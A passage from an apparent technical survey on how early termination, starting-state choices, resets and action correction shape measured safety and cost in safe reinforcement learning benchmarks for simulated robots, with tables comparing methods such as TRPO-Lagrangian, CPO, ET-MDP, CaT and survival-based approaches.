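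|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 868 | 15.1 |
| CPO | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 531 | 18.7 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 1,218 | 264.9 |
| SAC-LB | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1,175 | 369.3 |
| WCSAC | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 458 | 74.6 |

Over all of training, TRPO-Lagrangian was much safer than SAC-LB. Its hopper was speeding on 17% of steps, compared with 73% for SAC-LB. Its final policy met the cost limit, while SAC-LB's final policy had a cost almost 15 times the limit. The low early costs were misleading only about the early part of training.

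However, falling may have helped CPO pass at the end. The hopper earns a bonus for each step it stays upright, so its average episode can't last many more steps than its reward, unless it hops backwards. CPO's final reward was 531, so its episodes lasted at most about 531 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. A cost of 18.7 over that many steps is at least 0.035 per step. If the hopper had stayed up for all 1,000 steps and continued at that rate, its cost would have been at least 35, and it would have failed.

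Eckel and colleagues don't make this estimate, and it could be wrong if most of the speeding happened in a lunge just before the fall. The same calculation for TRPO-Lagrangian gives a rate of at least 0.017, but this lower bound doesn't show whether TRPO-Lagrangian would have passed in full-length episodes.

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison, and the closest evidence comes from outside safe reinforcement learning. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a technique for agents that must balance several rewards, in which the agent relearns from old episodes as if it had been aiming for the balance it actually reached. The technique made the hopper perform worse, with an effect size of −2.86. Turning off the hopper's early termination reduced the effect size to −0.51, with a confidence interval that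 included zero. The termination rule alone can therefore change a method's measured effect more than fivefold on this robot. The technique also did great harm with the swimmer and the half-cheetah, whose episodes never end early, so falls were not the only cause.

Short episodes can also hide violations in measures that cover the whole of training. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues report a cumulative violation score, which is the average excess of the episode cost over a limit of 25 during training, divided by 25. A score of zero means that the episode cost never exceeded the limit. But until a humanoid learns to balance, it falls within a few steps, so its episode cost can hardly exceed 25, however fast it moves.

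### What EMCC measures

EMCC stands for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. Eckel and colleagues introduced it because a total cost treats one long violation like many brief ones, and they consider the long one more dangerous. They calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
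3. In each rollout, meaning the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, take the largest of these ratios.
4. Keep only the rollouts with the highest values, which in the table above are the top 10%.
5. Average the values that remain.

Without the selection in step 4, the definition is

EMCC = E[ max over episodes τ in a rollout of m(τ) / l(τ) ]

where m(τ) is the longest unsafe run in episode τ and l(τ) is the episode's length.

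The next table applies it to the two robots from the start of this section, with one episode each. The result depends on whether the unsafe steps are consecutive or all separated by safe ones.

| Robot | Total cost | Cost rate | EMCC, one unsafe run | EMCC, isolated unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls after 40 steps | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Lasts 1,000 steps | 30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

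When both robots have the same pattern of unsafe steps, EMCC gives the falling robot the worse score, as the cost rate does, but the falling robot can score better if the patterns differ. A falling robot with isolated unsafe steps scores 0.025, slightly better than the 0.03 of a robot that lasts 1,000 steps and has all its unsafe steps consecutively.

Dividing by the episode length corrects for short episodes but creates a new distortion. A hopper that speeds on its first step and falls at once scores 1, the worst possible value, while one that speeds for 500 steps and then stays under the speed limit for another 500 scores 0.5. An agent can also improve its score by standing somewhere safe after a violation, which makes the episode longer without undoing any harm.

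Step 3 also makes the comparison between TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-LB uneven, because it takes the largest of ten values for one method and a single value for the other. For an agent that is unsafe throughout one episode in 100 and perfectly safe in the rest, the top 10% of rollouts average 0.10 with one episode per rollout and 0.96 with ten. The actual gap in the first third of training was only 0.85 to 0.76, and with three seeds, some of it could be chance. The claim that TRPO-Lagrangian explored less safely than SAC-LB early on is therefore weak, but the claim that its cost curve was misleading is stronger because it depends only on the episode lengths.

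EMCC and cost can also rank agents differently when every episode has the same length. In the Point robot's Goal task, SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC was between 0.07 and 0.11 and CPO's was 0.19 or 0.20, yet SAC-Lagrangian's cost rate in training was six times CPO's. SAC-Lagrangian's violations were evidently more frequent but shorter. In some of Eckel and colleagues' own Circle2D tasks, an agent that drove straight through the forbidden area and exceeded the cost limit had the lowest EMCC in later training. They recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which shows when an agent is over the limit.

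### Fixed lengths, terminal costs and better reporting

Turning early termination off, so that every episode lasts equally long, helps only where the danger continues after the fall, for example if the robot collapses inside a hazard zone and goes on incurring cost. In a speed-limit task it can make the problem worse. The robot that fell after 40 steps would lie on the ground for the other 960 without speeding. Its total cost would still be 20, but its cost rate would drop from 0.5 to 0.02, below the 0.03 of the robot that stayed up.

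Another way to hold the length constant is to restart the robot after each fall and add up its cost over 1,000 steps. The falling robot would then get 25 attempts and a cost of 500, against 30 for the other robot. Each total is the cost rate multiplied by 1,000, so a researcher who has recorded the episode lengths can calculate it without running anything again.

CRAX's Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training based on the cost per step, but its results tables use the total cost. A short, unsafe episode can therefore raise λ and still pass the final test.

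A terminal cost adds a penalty when the agent falls. CRAX has one in its Pathway task, and its effect depends on its size. The robot that fell after 40 steps has a cost of 20, so a penalty of 1 would leave it under the limit of 25, and only a penalty above 5 would put it over. With a penalty above 25, any policy that falls in every episode exceeds the limit, whatever else it does. Even with a penalty of 100, an otherwise safe policy could fall in a quarter of its episodes and stay within the limit.

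Tomilin and colleagues include the Pathway charge in their cost formula but don't give its value. FOCOPS passed all three levels of the task with costs between 6.2 and 6.8, while earning about a tenth of PPO's reward or less. If its walker fell in nearly every episode, the charge can't have been much more than 6, so a robot could fall and still pass. A terminal cost also combines falls and steps into hazards in one number, so readers can't tell from a low total how often each happened.

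Reporting the episode length next to the cost avoids these choices and takes almost no extra work. The average length alone isn't quite enough, because an average of 750 steps could mean that every robot fell at step 750, or that a quarter fell immediately and the rest finished. Reporting the shares of episodes that ended in a fall, a violation, a success or at the time limit would distinguish these cases.

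Papers that report a cost rate should also state how they averaged it. Suppose half of a policy's episodes end in a fall after 40 steps with a cost of 20, and the other half last 1,000 steps with a cost of 30. Dividing the total cost by the total steps gives 0.048, while averaging the episodes' rates gives 0.265. The lower figure is correct as a rate per step, but it gives little weight to the episodes that end in a fall because they contain few steps.

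Where a paper doesn't report episode length, the bonus for staying upright can be used to estimate it roughly, as with CPO's hopper. CRAX's Humanoid Height task gives a bonus of 1 per step and deducts at most about 0.17 for effort. FOCOPS received a total reward of 376 on level 3, so unless its humanoid moved backwards, its episodes lasted no more than about 450 of the 1,000 steps on average. FOCOPS counted as safe on this level, with a cost of 7.7.

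Plots of cost within an episode can show when violations happen if they also mark where each episode ended. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) plots the running total of cost in 40 episodes per task against the limit of 25. Each line stays flat after termination, but it also stays flat while a robot walks safely. Without a mark where the episode ended, the flat line after a fall at step 100 looks the same as 900 steps of safe walking.

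## How termination teaches safety without a safety method

Ending an episode early when the robot falls can lower its measured cost, but over the course of training it also discourages falling. A robot that earns reward as it moves earns nothing more once the episode ends, so an algorithm that maximizes only reward will tend to learn balance without a cost signal, cost limit or safety method.

### How lost reward acts as a penalty

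Suppose a robot earns a reward of r at every step and has N steps left after the current one. It can take a careful step, which earns r, or a hasty one, which earns r + b but tips the robot over with probability p and so ends the episode. If it steps carefully from then on, its expected totals are:

careful: r + N·r

hasty: r + b + (1 − p)·N·r

The careful step is better if b < p·N·r.

With r = 1, N = 900 and p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 9, so the robot should take a hasty step only if the bonus is more than nine times what an ordinary step earns. The termination rule amounts to a penalty of 900 for falling, even though the reward function includes no explicit penalty.

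Now keep the environment and its termination rule the same, but change the sign of the reward so that r = −1, as in tasks that penalize the agent for each time step. The right-hand side becomes −9, so the hasty step is better even if it earns no bonus or adds a penalty of up to 9. Falling over ends the losses, so the robot should try to fall.

When episodes have a fixed length, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change how policies rank, because every policy's total rises by the same amount. When episodes can end early, the constant rewards the agent for each step it survives. The standard hopper's bonus for staying upright is a constant of this kind.

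Most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying each one by γ for every step of delay. This caps N at γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for the common choice of γ = 0.99. The robot then loses about 99 steps' worth of reward by falling instead of 900, but the penalty is still heavy.

The algorithm learns about this penalty through its value estimates, which predict how much reward the agent will collect from each state onwards. It updates each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. A fall ends the episode, so the algorithm uses zero for the next state's value. If other states have positive values, this lowers the estimate for the state before the fall, and later updates lower the estimates for the states leading up to it. When a time limit ends the episode, well-written code still uses the next state's estimated value, because the agent did nothing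 to cause that ending.

### Turning a cost limit into a termination rule

Sun and colleagues built a way of solving constrained problems on this effect. Their early-terminated Markov decision process, or ET-MDP, starts from a CMDP with a cost limit d and a horizon of H steps, and changes it as follows:

1. The state gains an extra number, the total cost so far in the episode.
2. While that total is at or below d, the environment works as before and pays the usual reward.
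3. Once the total exceeds d, the agent moves to a state it cannot leave and receives a terminal reward rₑ.

The ET-MDP has no constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. Sun and colleagues prove that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy in the ET-MDP is also the best in the original CMDP.

The proof compares two groups of policies. A policy that respects the limit never triggers the termination, so it earns the same reward in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit earns only what it collected before the violation, plus rₑ. The best safe policy therefore wins if

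rₑ < (reward of the best safe policy) − (most reward any unsafe policy collects before its violation)

If every step's reward is between 0 and 1, any rₑ below −H is low enough.

The proposition assumes a fixed horizon and an environment without randomness. A deterministic policy then has the same cost every time it starts from the same state, so limiting the average cost is equivalent to limiting each episode's cost. The two limits differ when the environment is random. The policy described earlier, with nine zero-cost episodes and one of cost 250, satisfies an average limit of 25, but the ET-MDP would end the costly episode early. The best ET-MDP policy can therefore be more cautious than the CMDP requires. Safety Gym changes its layout at every reset, so the proposition does not strictly cover the Safety Gym tasks in the same paper.

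The terminal reward must also be chosen by hand. Sun and colleagues used −10 in their mazes and −1 elsewhere. When they lowered it in three navigation tasks, the agents became more cautious, incurring less cost but also earning less reward. The terminal reward thus behaves much like the fixed penalties that Ray and colleagues argued against.

Another argument for the ET-MDP is that it saves experience, because the agent doesn't explore beyond a violation. For problems where the agent cannot return from an unsafe state, Sun and colleagues bound the worst-case loss of reward during learning. Their bound improves on the CMDP's by a factor of at least |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1), where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of unsafe ones. With 50 unsafe states out of 100, the factor is about 2. However, the CMDP's bound comes from a problem whose constraint is so loose that every policy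 satisfies it, so the ratio does not compare the two approaches on the same problem.

### Mazes, hazards and walking robots

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues used TD3, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and added a recurrent network that summarises the agent's last few steps. They call the combination Context TD3. In their maze tasks, the agent starts in the middle of a square map and has 32 steps to reach a target on the right edge without touching lava. It earns a reward of 30 for each step on the target and loses 0.1 for every other step. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

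| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Context TD3 with early termination | 10 | 8 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that hasn't yet found the target earns a negative reward at every step, which can make ending the episode attractive. Wandering for all 32 steps gives a total reward of −3.2, so a terminal reward of −10 is enough to keep the agent out of the lava. With the −1 used in the other tasks, an agent with more than about ten steps of wandering left would do better to walk into the lava.

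The table shows that the complete system worked well, but not how much termination contributed. It is unclear whether the plain TD3 agent trained under the same termination rule. If it did, an agent trained with termination but without the recurrent network succeeded only twice in ten attempts.

The Safety Gym tests used the Goal task with the Point robot, under a cost limit of 25, and with the Car robot, under a limit of 50. A third task, Point Gather, allowed one collision with a bomb per ten episodes. During training, Sun and colleagues replaced all these limits with zero and ended each episode at the first unsafe step. They report that Context TD3 reached the best combination of high reward and low cost on all three tasks, but they present the results only as curves. In the Car task, the zero limit gave lower cost and higher reward than a version that tracked the remaining budget. It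 is unclear whether the episodes used to measure cost also ended at the first violation. If they did, no episode's cost could have exceeded 1.

Sun and colleagues' experiment with walking robots is better evidence about termination itself. They trained TD3 and Context TD3 on the hopper, the walker and the humanoid, with and without the rule that ends the episode after a fall, and removed the bonus for staying upright from the training reward. Both algorithms learned to walk only when the rule was in place. TD3 contains nothing designed for safety, so it learned to stay upright because of the termination rule.

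The experiment doesn't show exactly how the rule helped. Lost reward is one explanation, and the terminal reward of −1 may have contributed. Sun and colleagues emphasise that the rule also shrinks the set of states the agent has to learn about. Without it, an untrained robot gathers most of its experience while lying on the ground.

### What the agent never practises

The smaller set of states is also a weakness, which Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. They had an agent move at random through a map containing lava. The agent wandered widely when the lava had no effect, but saw only a limited region around its starting point when the lava ended the episode. They use the recurrent network because it is hard to learn from so little of the map. When every episode started in the same place, Context TD3 did much better than plain TD3.

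An agent trained this way also has no experience of what comes after a violation. Suppose touching a flower bed always ended a delivery robot's training episode. If a pedestrian later bumps the robot into one, its network must choose actions in a situation that never occurred in training. The robot might back out, stop, or drive on through the flowers, and its record of rarely touching flower beds gives no information about which it will do.

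Sun and colleagues argue that an ideal policy never breaks the constraint, so it doesn't need to learn how to continue afterwards. This is reasonable in a maze where the agent fully controls its own movement, but less convincing for a robot that people can push.

They also give a case in which their zero-limit shortcut fails outright. The agent starts inside a ring of costly ground, and the cost limit allows it to cross the ring once. If every training episode ends when the agent reaches the ring, the agent never learns how to behave outside it, so it cannot find the policy that uses the permitted crossing.

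### Termination as hidden supervision

Researchers who train agents from human judgements encountered the same effect earlier, as a source of contamination. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents that could not see the task's reward. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the agents learned a reward function from their choices. The researchers wanted to see how much the agents could learn from the comparisons alone.

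The standard robot tasks ended the episode when the robot fell over, so an agent whose learned reward happened to be positive would have tried to stay upright before anyone had expressed a preference about falling. Christiano and colleagues recognised that these endings encoded information about the task, and removed all variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, they replaced the termination rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about through the comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when the game ended. The game still restarted, but the agent saw one continuous episode.

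They did not measure how much the endings would have helped. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic environments for algorithms that learn from human data, includes two tasks that show the bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or, after two steps at the earliest, end the episode by leaving for a third state. In EarlyTerm+, every step gives a reward of 1, so the agent should stay and collect 10. In EarlyTerm−, every step gives a reward of −1, so the agent should leave as soon as it can, for a total of −2.

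An algorithm that learns correctly from its training data should do well on both tasks. One that is biased toward long episodes will do well on EarlyTerm+ and badly on EarlyTerm−, and one that is biased toward short episodes will do the reverse.

Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards an agent for behaving so much like an expert that a classifier cannot tell them apart. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. All three were given expert demonstrations of the right behaviour. Their results differed because the code for the first two biased rewards towards positive values, while the code for the third biased them towards negative values.

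An implementation of Christiano and colleagues' own method compared segments of equal length and ignored episode endings. Every segment in these two tasks therefore earned the same reward, so the agent learned nothing from the comparisons and kept its random initial reward function. Its scores across 15 training runs ranged from random to expert level. Some agents matched the expert only because their initial reward function happened to favour the right episode length.

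These are toy tasks, and real robots are much harder to keep upright by luck. But a walking benchmark that ends episodes at a fall resembles EarlyTerm+. Unless it is paired with a version in which long episodes are wrong, an agent that simply prefers long episodes looks the same as one that has learned what the training signal was meant to teach.

### Termination as a deliberate method

Other researchers use termination on purpose. In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot called Solo-12 to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its own body. The robot had to respect more than 60 constraint terms, such as limits on the torque at each joint.

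Chane-Sane and colleagues tested a rule, modelled on Sun and colleagues' ET-MDP, that ends the episode at every violation. Their agent earned zero reward on flat ground in simulation. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives any reward to learn from. Their version used PPO without ET-MDP's recurrent network, so it did not test the full method, but it shows how badly limited state visitation can hurt learning when there are many constraints.

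CaT replaces the certain ending with a probability of ending. At each step, constraint i contributes

δᵢ = pᵢ · min(1, violation / recent maximum violation)

and the largest δᵢ becomes the termination probability δ. The algorithm doesn't actually stop the simulation. It multiplies the current reward and everything after it by 1 − δ, which has the same effect on average. Suppose p is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its limit by half the recent maximum. Then δ is 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of its future reward. After ten such steps in a row it keeps about 26%. A smaller violation costs less, so the robot can learn to recover from one, and since the simulation continues, it gets to practise doing so.

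Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions and hard foot impacts, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints. The table gives their results on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs. N-P3O is their version of an existing constrained method.

| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| ET-MDP rule | 0 | not applicable |
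| CaT with p = 1 for all constraints | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

On the real robot, CaT succeeded in 79.4% of trials and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It was weak at climbing stairs sideways, where it succeeded in only 42.5% of trials, and many of its failures occurred because the robot did not attempt the climb. When Chane-Sane and colleagues also made following the commanded speed a constraint, so that standing still reduced future reward, success on that obstacle rose to 85%, but time over the torque limit there rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

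The method assumes that rewards are never negative. Chane-Sane and colleagues point out that a designer can always arrange this by adding a constant, as long as the reward has a lower bound. If future rewards were negative, multiplying them by 0.875 would bring them closer to zero, and the robot would gain by violating its constraints.

Sometimes a person decides when an episode ends. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) consider an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who grows more likely to stop the agent as the costs of its mistakes add up. The agent never sees these costs and has to estimate them from whether the episode continues. Each step the observer allows is also informative, since it suggests that the agent's recent behaviour was tolerable.

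Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game in which the agent earned reward for overtaking and a simulated passenger disliked the agent picking up coins. A standard policy gradient agent scored 5.3, and 5.9 with a fixed penalty for being stopped. TermPG, which estimates the hidden costs and discounts future reward by the estimated chance of being stopped, scored 8.7. When a model of five human supervisors' decisions determined termination, the three scores were 4.9, 7.4 and 8.3, respectively. The scores measure reward, not the number of coins, so they show only indirectly how well the agents respected the passenger's wishes.

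The TermPG paper notes that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned goals, though they may appear to conflict, because an agent that survives longer collects more reward. This holds in the paper's model because every reward is between 0 and 1. The standard agent also lost its remaining reward whenever the passenger stopped it, so TermPG's advantage came from using a signal that every agent had better than the standard agent did.

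### Survival methods on Safety-Gymnasium

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out what problem such methods actually solve. At a step with violation c, their agent "survives" with probability

α = exp(−λ·c)

where λ sets how strict the rule is. As in CaT, the simulation continues, and the algorithm multiplies current and future reward by α. Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward is the same as adding a bonus proportional to the probability of survival. This is the general form of the sign change in the two-action example.

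The survival bonus can be all the incentive an agent needs to stay safe. Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated human body with 22 muscles to walk, using a reward of 1 minus effort, and then trained it for survival alone. The probability of survival was 0.691 with the ordinary reward and 0.683 with the survival objective, so the constant 1 in the reward already provided as much incentive to survive as the training could use.

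They also tested two algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five training runs of a million steps each. VT-MPO adds survival-weighted value estimates to an existing algorithm, MPO, and AS-SAC applies the same idea to SAC. The table gives average reward, with average cost in brackets.

| Task | MPO (ignores cost) | VT-MPO | AS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 1,136 (254) | 829 (1.3) | 2,779 (0.4) |
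| Half-cheetah Velocity | 8,654 (979) | 2,021 (1.6) | 2,608 (0.2) |
| Hopper Velocity | 1,643 (410) | 1,293 (0.2) | 681 (3.5) |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,395 (1.2) | 2,683 (0.3) | 5,549 (0.0) |
| Racecar Circle | 1.1 (10.8) | 1.0 (7.3) | 26.6 (22.6) |
| Point Push | 6.3 (36.3) | 1.8 (13.4) | −0.3 (80.7) |
| Point Goal | 28.0 (56.5) | 15.6 (59.6) | 25.6 (57.6) |
| Car Button | 26.0 (250) | 15.5 (303) | 0.1 (311) |

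VT-MPO met the limit on six tasks, but plain MPO also met it on two of those. On Humanoid Velocity, all eight methods met the limit, including plain PPO, whose reward was only 506. The standard humanoid earns a bonus of 5 for each step it stays upright, so PPO's humanoid probably fell after about 100 of its 1,000 steps, leaving it little time to exceed the speed limit.

The other four passes are evidence for the method. The half-cheetah gives the cleanest comparison, because its episodes never end early. There, VT-MPO's value estimates cut the cost from 979 to 1.6 and the reward by about three quarters. AS-SAC is harder to judge, because the comparison has no SAC agent that ignores cost.

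On Car Button, both survival methods had higher costs than plain MPO. Milosevic and colleagues describe this task as the clearest mismatch between survival and a limit on total cost. The survival probability is almost the same for a bad episode and a much worse one. For example, one policy might incur a cost of 10 in half its episodes and another a cost of 1,000 in half, with no cost in the rest. Ignoring discounting, both policies would survive about half the time with λ = 0.9, the final value in these experiments. But their average costs would be 5 and 500, so the first would easily meet the cost limit and the second would far exceed it.

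Milosevic and colleagues show that survival determines average cost if costs build up in a particular exponential pattern, and they checked for that pattern in agents trained without constraints. One of the pattern's two requirements is that a fitted constant equal 100. It was 80.8 for the half-cheetah and 76.9 for the ant, but only 20.8 for Car Button. Changing λ didn't make AS-SAC work on Car Button. With λ fixed at 0.005, it got a reward of 11.3 and a cost of 232, and with λ at 0.1, both were zero.

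The mismatch is only a warning that the method may fail, and none of the other methods met the limit on Car Button within a million steps either. On Point Goal, where the check was inconclusive, AS-SAC met the limit after three million steps, with a cost of 23.3 and a reward of 18.1.

### Who gets the credit

A defender of termination can fairly call it a safety method like any other. CaT requires changing only a few lines of a standard algorithm, and it worked on a real robot. A robot that avoids collisions because they reduced its future reward during training is no less safe than one trained with a Lagrange multiplier.

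When the termination rule is part of the benchmark, every agent learns from it, including the baselines, but a paper may credit the whole result to its new algorithm. Suppose an untrained walker falls in every episode. After training under a rule that ends episodes at a fall, plain PPO falls in 4% of episodes and a new safety method in 3%. The new method has reduced falls by one percentage point, and the reward and the termination rule account for the other 96. If the paper leaves out PPO, the new method appears to have eliminated nearly all the falls.

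Cheng and colleagues applied the rule to every agent in their modified tasks. This helps in ranking the methods, but it doesn't show how much of the winning agent's safety came from its method.

The problem is more serious when the termination rule and the cost cover the same events. In the velocity tasks, the rule covers falls and the cost covers speeding. Termination teaches the hopper to balance but gives it no reason to slow down, which is why plain MPO's hopper had a cost of 410. A safety method that lowers this cost without making the hopper fall achieves something the rule could not. In *SafeExplorer*, the rule and the baselines' cost both cover falls, so an agent that earns positive reward for staying up already has a reason to avoid everything the cost would penalise.

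## Starting states, resets and physics that prevent violations

A termination rule gives an agent a reason to avoid danger. An environment can also protect an agent that has learned nothing about danger. It can start every episode in a safe state, block or correct unsafe actions, and reset the world after each episode.

### How starting states enter the average cost

A policy's average cost is an average over starting states:

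C(π) = Σₛ μ(s) · C(π, s)

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s, and C(π, s) is the average total cost of the episodes that start there. The environment's designer chooses μ. If no episode starts in a state, that state affects the cost only if the agent reaches it during an episode.

Suppose a delivery robot can steer around a hazard it sees from a distance, but turns too slowly to avoid one right beside it. Its average cost is 5 when it starts in open space and 45 when it starts beside a hazard. If a share q of episodes starts beside a hazard, its average cost is 5 + 40q, so under a limit of 25 the same robot passes if q is at most half and fails otherwise.

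For any q above zero, this robot would violate a stricter constraint that must hold from every starting state, like the formal one in CRAX. But the robot would satisfy that constraint in an environment that never starts an episode beside a hazard.

### Where robots, goals and hazards can appear

Safety Gym's random layouts follow spacing rules. According to the source file *engine.py*, every object has a keep-out radius. The program places the robot first, then the other objects one by one. It rejects any position where the new object's keep-out circle would overlap that of an existing object.

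By default, the robot, the goal and each hazard have a keep-out radius of 0.4 metres, so their centres are at least 0.8 metres apart. Hazards and goals are circles with a radius of 0.3 metres, so the robot's centre starts at least 0.5 metres outside the nearest hazard, and the edge of the goal is at least 0.2 metres from the edge of any hazard. The program then calculates the cost of the layout and stops with an error if the cost isn't zero.

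Each new goal during the episode must satisfy the same separation rule, but the robot continues from its current position. A safe start therefore matters more in short episodes. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it protects the robot only briefly before the robot drives close to hazards.

A designer can change all these settings. The code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* sets a keep-out radius of 0.18 metres for hazards in the Goal task and 0.305 metres for the goal, so a hazard's centre can be as close as 0.485 metres to the goal's. Level 1 has eight hazards in a square three metres wide, and level 2 has ten in a square four metres wide, which is about 30% fewer hazards per square metre. Level 2 is still more crowded overall because it adds ten vases that incur a cost, while hitting the single vase at level 1 incurs none.

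These squares limit where objects can appear, but the robot can leave them. The list of objects in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation includes no walls, so a robot outside the square has nothing to hit. This may explain some of the low-cost, negative-reward results described earlier. The task rewards the robot for each metre it moves towards the goal and deducts the same amount for each metre it moves away. If C-TRPO's robot reached no goals and the rate was 1 per metre, as in Safety Gym, its average reward of −2.5 at level 2 means it finished an average of 2.5 metres further from the goal than it started. In a square four metres wide, that would often put the robot outside.

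Under these rules, no episode starts with a violation in progress, so an agent never has to deal with one it didn't cause. With Safety Gym's default spacing, no goal overlaps a hazard, so the agent never has to choose between reaching a goal and staying safe once there. Hazards don't move during an episode, so none appears beside a robot that was in open space. A note in the code lists random starting joint positions as unfinished work, which suggests that the four-legged Doggo always starts in the same pose.

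Other tasks have much narrower starts. At level 0 of the Race task, Safety-Gymnasium starts the robot inside a box about 0.18 by 0.35 metres. Safety-Gymnasium's *formula one* documentation describes another racing task, where the robot starts level 0 at one of seven checkpoints. If the harder levels use the same starts, a good score on them measures only how well the robot drives the track from those places.

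### Circle2D and its switches

Most suites spread their choices about starting states, resets and physics across the code. Circle2D, a small environment introduced by Eckel and colleagues in 2024, exposes several of them as settings. The agent moves on a plane and receives more reward the closer it is to the centre of a large circle. Most of the circle is a forbidden region, where each step incurs a cost of 1. The agent starts to the right of the circle, and the best safe position is at the end of a corridor cut into the left side, so a safe agent has to go around. An episode lasts up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5.

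Three of the settings bear directly on safety:

| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent can enter the forbidden region | Yes | The environment reverses any move into the region |
| Whether a cost triggers a reset | No | The environment resets when a cost occurs |
| Whether episodes can start inside the region | No | The agent may have to leave the region before doing anything else |

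The reset setting alone could determine whether an agent meets the cost limit. An agent that drives straight through the circle incurs a cost of about 9, well over the limit. If a reset at the first costly step also ended the episode, the same agent would incur a cost of 1 and pass. Allowing starts inside the region would raise costs, because even a perfect agent would incur some on the way out. Eckel and colleagues report no results with either setting changed.

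They did test the first setting. Levels 0 and 1 have the same geometry, but at level 0 the agent cannot enter the forbidden region. If it tries, the environment reverses the move and still assigns a cost of 1. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 100 test episodes after each. The cost rates cover all of training.

| Method | Return, level 0 | Cost, level 0 | Return, level 1 | Cost, level 1 | Cost rate, level 0 | Cost rate, level 1 |
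|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −21.32 | 11.61 | 4.68 (probably −4.68) | 9.39 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CPO | −21.65 | 19.58 | −25.28 | 6.98 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | −14.47 | 0 | −13.70 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| SAC-LB | −15.76 | 0 | −15.56 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| WCSAC | −19.04 | 1.65 | −18.09 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The same three methods pass at both levels, so the barrier didn't help any method meet the limit. It also raised CPO's cost from 6.98 to 19.58. An agent that drives through the region soon leaves it, but one that keeps pushing against a barrier incurs cost at every step. CPO's agents pushed against the barrier on about 39% of their steps.

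The result depends on counting attempted moves toward the cost. If the environment had reversed those moves without counting them, all five methods, including CPO, would have had zero cost at level 0.

TRPO-Lagrangian's result at level 0 also varied greatly between episodes. The worst half of its episodes had an average cost of 23.23, twice the overall average, so the other half must have had zero cost. The starting position varies within a box, so the agent may have got past the barrier from some positions and become stuck from others. If so, a smaller starting box in the right place might have produced a perfect score instead of a clear failure.

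With only three training runs, one bad run can change the average a lot. SAC-Lagrangian's cost of 3.32 at level 1 is about what you would expect if one run drove through the circle and two avoided it. Eckel and colleagues describe this kind of split for SAC-Lagrangian at level 2, and say that at level 1 only SAC-LB settled in the corridor without breaking the limit. SAC-Lagrangian's pass at level 1 is therefore weak evidence that it is safe at that level.

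### Environments that correct actions

Reversing a forbidden move is a simple form of action correction, which is common in industrial simulations. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) contains nine environments from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The agents run power grids, supply chains and chemical plants, and the environments often adjust an impossible decision before carrying it out.

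In the factory scheduling environment, for example, an agent might order a batch of 80 units when there is only enough material for 50. The environment then:

1. reduces the batch to 50;
2. uses up the material and later delivers the product;
3. adds a cost proportional to the 30 units it removed.

Because of step 3, the cost still reflects the agent's mistake. Ramanujam and colleagues contrast their suite with OR-Gym (2020) and SustainGym (2023), which have no separate cost signal. They write that those suites mainly use "truncation" for simple constraints and handle more complex ones by deducting reward.

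The meaning of "truncation" varies. In Safety-Gymnasium, an episode is truncated when it reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. When Ramanujam and colleagues compare their environment with OR-Gym and SustainGym, truncation means cutting a value back to its permitted range, so that a tank with a capacity of 100 holds 100 even if the agent tries to put in 120. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the word for ending an episode early, and say that this does not happen in their factory environment even when the agent violates a constraint. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the older suites end episodes at a violation. It is also inconsistent about SustainGym, since one table lists truncation and reward penalties and another lists only reward penalties.

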